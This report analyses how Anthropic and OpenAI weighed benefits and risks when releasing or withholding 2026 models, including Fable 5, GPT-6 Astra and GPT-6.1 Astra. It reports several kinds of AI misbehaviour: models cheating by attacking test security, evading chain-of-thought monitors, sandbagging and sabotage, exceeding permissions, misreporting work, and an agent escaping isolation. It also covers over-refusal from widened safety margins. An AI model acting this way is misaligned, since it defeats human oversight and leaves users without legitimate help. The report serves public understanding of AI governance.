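Officials acted case by case, and no general rule told Anthropic in advance how strong its safeguards had to be. But this is the only decision of the year in which an outside party overruled the company.

After the government lifted the restriction, Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a wider safety margin, so its safeguards now also blocked some requests that were fairly clearly benign. Anthropic attributed this to an "abundance of caution". Techzine expected users to find it frustrating.

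Widening a margin is a small benefit-risk decision. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10,000 security-related requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter stops 80 of the harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it stops 95 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. The wider margin therefore blocks 15 more harmful requests and 900 more legitimate ones, or 60 legitimate requests for each harmful one. It is worth adopting only if a harmful answer is, on average, more than 60 times as bad as a refused legitimate request. That is easy to believe when the request could lead to an attack on a hospital network, but less so when it would only help somebody deface a website.

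Anthropic later proposed a common scale for rating safeguard bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much dangerous ability a bypass exposes, how easily people could turn that ability into a weapon, and how easily they could discover the bypass. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the effort, but OpenAI did not. A shared scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass was serious.

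OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and released them in stages, apparently because of the restriction on Fable 5. Developers had used staged release before, most famously for GPT-2, but in 2026 they had to consider that the government might withdraw a model after launch.

### Model 2: a model nobody planned to sell

Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August Risk Report, was stronger than Mythos 5, and the company had no current plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release and that Model 2 was one of them. By that account, Model 2 was not another model withheld because it was too dangerous.

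So Model 2 is weak evidence about how Anthropic weighs benefits and risks. The company named no benefit it was giving up and no risk that ruled out a release. It found the model noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

A model can create risk without being released. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and longer tasks that the model carried out by itself. A benefit-risk test that starts only when a company plans to sell a model would never have applied to it. Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports did cover Model 2, but the company was less confident in this assessment than in previous ones because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

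### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's own written rules. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a broad goal.

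OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning that the model used tools to carry out a task. If a monitor raised a serious alarm, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new standards for research took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

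By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

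OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Its Preparedness Framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI interpreted this to mean that the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with Astra, and had to detect and contain the model quickly if it did something dangerous that nobody had requested.

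OpenAI tested whether malicious users could talk Astra into helping them. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore could not rely on refusals alone. It added programs called classifiers to check conversations for misuse, and it applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky.

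OpenAI based its test for unrequested actions on the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. It gave each model very difficult hacking exercises and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, finding no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

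The evidence on monitoring was less favourable. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Astra had more control over those notes and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

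That matters because monitoring was part of OpenAI's case for release. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but monitors miss 30% of cases instead of 10%, undetected misbehaviour rises by half. OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The fall is encouraging, but some of it could come from Astra being harder to catch. OpenAI pointed out that its worrying results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

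The main benefit OpenAI named was that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. It did not estimate the size of this benefit or weigh it against the remaining probability of harm. The benefit did affect who got the full model. The public version refused advanced hacking work, but a small group of testers could use the model for it. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through an access scheme called Daybreak Blue.

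OpenAI conceded that these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security, such as a long task the model was doing on its own. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI chose to start with too many refusals and reduce them later.

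OpenAI's board could have reversed the decision to release Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research contributed evaluations to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but neither could veto the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: obedient or persistent

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

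Jain described a "trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A user who asks an agent to update a database wants it to keep trying if the first method fails. But if the agent lacks permission, it should stop. A model trained to overcome obstacles may instead treat the missing permission as another obstacle.

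The same tendency therefore produces both the benefit and the risk. Suppose that 100 tasks run into an obstacle. A cautious model completes 50 of them and exceeds its permissions once, while a persistent one completes 80 and exceeds its permissions four times. The persistent model completes 30 more tasks but commits three more violations, so it is better only if a violation is less than ten times as bad as an unfinished task. That could be true for an agent that formats documents in a private folder, but not for one that can change a company's payment system.

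A model's persistence may help the user finish a task while harming someone else, such as the owner of a computer system the model breaks into. This is a reason to set a limit on violations instead of letting each customer choose how to balance them against persistence. Honest reporting also matters, because a user who gets a misleading account of the work can't notice the violation and undo it.

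Developers can sometimes improve both sides of a trade-off at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. Jain's trade-off may likewise shrink as training improves, but the company still has to choose a balance for its current model.

OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers because a model that exceeds its permissions will do so even for honest ones. Selling it only to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would have kept out people with bad intentions but would not have solved this problem.

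Jain called OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high" but didn't say what a model must do to meet it. The Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, whereas Jain described faults in the model's everyday behaviour. OpenAI withheld the model for reasons that its published thresholds don't clearly cover, as also happened with Mythos Preview.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: the replacement

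OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving the previous version. The benefits it named in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* were commercial and practical: better documents and code, better use of computers, and lower costs.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was its first public one to reach the High level for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It was also at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its notes. It had also become easier to trick into giving harmful answers, which OpenAI partly corrected by making it refuse more high-risk requests.

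OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the shelved version, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted more of it.

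Results of the tests for biological weapons capabilities depended heavily on who ran them. OpenAI's tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi's best guess was that the model had recognised the tests and held back, perhaps unintentionally. If he is right, this is a serious problem for capability thresholds, because a model that underperforms on a test could receive weaker safeguards than it needs.

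### OpenAI's staged reviews

The day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described how it now decides when a model may move from training to public use. The process divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each new stage. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

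| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed computing environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Public use | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's alignment, misuse filters and investigation after the event |

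OpenAI relies on isolation at the research stage because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Its researchers also use models in larger groups than customers normally would, and set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

A central control system can now stop a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, but an incident on 20 September suggests that deciding to stop one may take longer. An agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the work. A faster shutdown system would have saved much of that time only if staff had already decided to use it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models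 until 1 October while it investigated.

OpenAI considers the move from research to internal use a major increase in risk because a misbehaving model could then affect the company's own systems. Before that move, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work. OpenAI then uses the model's behaviour with employees as evidence for the next decision. Before a public release, it also runs automated attacks on the safeguards, reviews the alarms from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

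This sequence is somewhat like drug trials, in which a company starts with a few people and learns from each stage before exposing more. The research and internal stages also cover a gap seen with Model 2, because the reviews start before anyone plans a sale. However, when an employee uses an AI agent, its mistakes can affect outsiders who have not volunteered.

The November process also includes safety cases, which shift the burden of proof to the staff who want to go ahead. OpenAI had described its early thinking on them in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It wanted structured safety documents before anyone continued a major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It called safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star".

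The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that those guidelines did not cover internal use or public release. Some of the proposed rules could stop a training run, though. For example, a developer would set a limit on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt training if the model exceeds the limit. Developers would also log agents' actions in a form that nobody could alter, so that investigators could trust the records.

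OpenAI still makes its own release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to its models, data and staff. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The four organizations can look for mistakes and report some of them publicly, but as ITPro describes it, they get no vote on a release.

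Better reviews also need better measurements. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that no developer can test a model in every situation, so tests measure what the company wants to know only indirectly. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests, the reverse of the usual fear that a model will behave well in a test and badly in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests helped to rank them. But a company that compared a test score directly with a fixed limit could overestimate or underestimate how well a model would behave in real use.

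### Who gets the model, and with which limits

In most of these cases, the company could decide whether to release the model, who would get it, and what it would do for each user.

| Model | What the company or others measured | Rule behind the decision | Benefit named | Decision | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Flaws found, and risk of harmful acts by the model | The company's judgement, outside its thresholds | Time for defenders to fix software | Selected defenders only | Anthropic's board |
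| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whether weaker models could find the same flaws | Government export controls | Strong performance on harmless work | Two forms, withdrawn and then restored | The US government, which did |
| Model 2 | Performance on internal tasks | None that called for a release decision | None | Internal use only | Anthropic's board |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking skill, refusals and behaviour when tempted to cheat | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Help for defenders | Public release, with hacking skills for a few | OpenAI's board |
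| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within scope, and honest reporting | An unpublished bar | More persistence | Withheld | OpenAI's board |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The same dangers as GPT-6 Astra, plus self-improvement | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Better and cheaper professional work | Public release, with hacking skills for fewer people | OpenAI's board |

A model that fails a benefit-risk test for public release may pass one for restricted release. Suppose releasing a model to everyone would give defenders 100 units of benefit but help attackers cause 150 units of harm. The model would fail a yes-or-no test. If releasing it only to vetted defenders would produce 60 units of benefit and 5 of harm, that release would pass. The company can then offer the public a filtered version and judge it separately.

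But the results depend on how good the vetting and filters are. Large, well-known organisations are easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, although the volunteer may need the help more. OpenAI tightened its vetting for GPT-6.2 Astra by limiting the version that refuses the fewest hacking requests to a smaller group, under a scheme called Daybreak Red. This should reduce misuse, but some defenders will lose a tool they could have used well.

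None of the companies published reasons that put benefits and harms in the same units. Almost all their measurements were of risk, such as the 91.5% refusal rate and the 56% of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat. They described the benefits in words or, for Mythos Preview, gave a count of flaws found. OpenAI reported that monitoring added 20% to computing costs, but did not estimate how much harm it would prevent. The companies may have made such estimates privately, but outsiders could not have predicted any of these decisions from the published figures.

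### Reading the commercial motives

Commercial interests make these decisions harder to interpret, because a cautious choice can also be profitable. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but participants would still pay for it after using up their free credits, at $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. They could buy access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all partners in the project.

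A company that calls its model too dangerous for the public also advertises the model's power. Techzine suspected that Anthropic was trying to "fuel hype with fear", and thought this backfired when the government took the warning seriously and restricted Fable 5. It also thought Anthropic would gain from writing the common scale for bypasses, because competitors would then have to follow a system Anthropic had designed for its own products. These suspicions don't show that the company invented the danger. Anthropic lost three weeks of sales of its best public model, and outsiders had their own reasons to worry about software that finds thousands of unknown flaws.

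OpenAI's motives are just as mixed. It gave up revenue by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, so another incident could have hurt it more than a delay. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that OpenAI advertised better results than Anthropic's strongest Fable model at a fraction of the cost. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI had a reason to want the safety review finished by then. California has since sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

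OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were applying similar standards, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported on 1 December. Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for new models by six weeks, but said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI now wants shared limits on capability, and wants each company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed a limit. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models, which had become harder with GPT-6 Astra and again with GPT-6.2.

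Shared limits would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, but OpenAI left open who would enforce them. It proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so nobody else can check them. A competitor that suspected a commercial motive behind the proposal could not verify that OpenAI's own models were within the limit.
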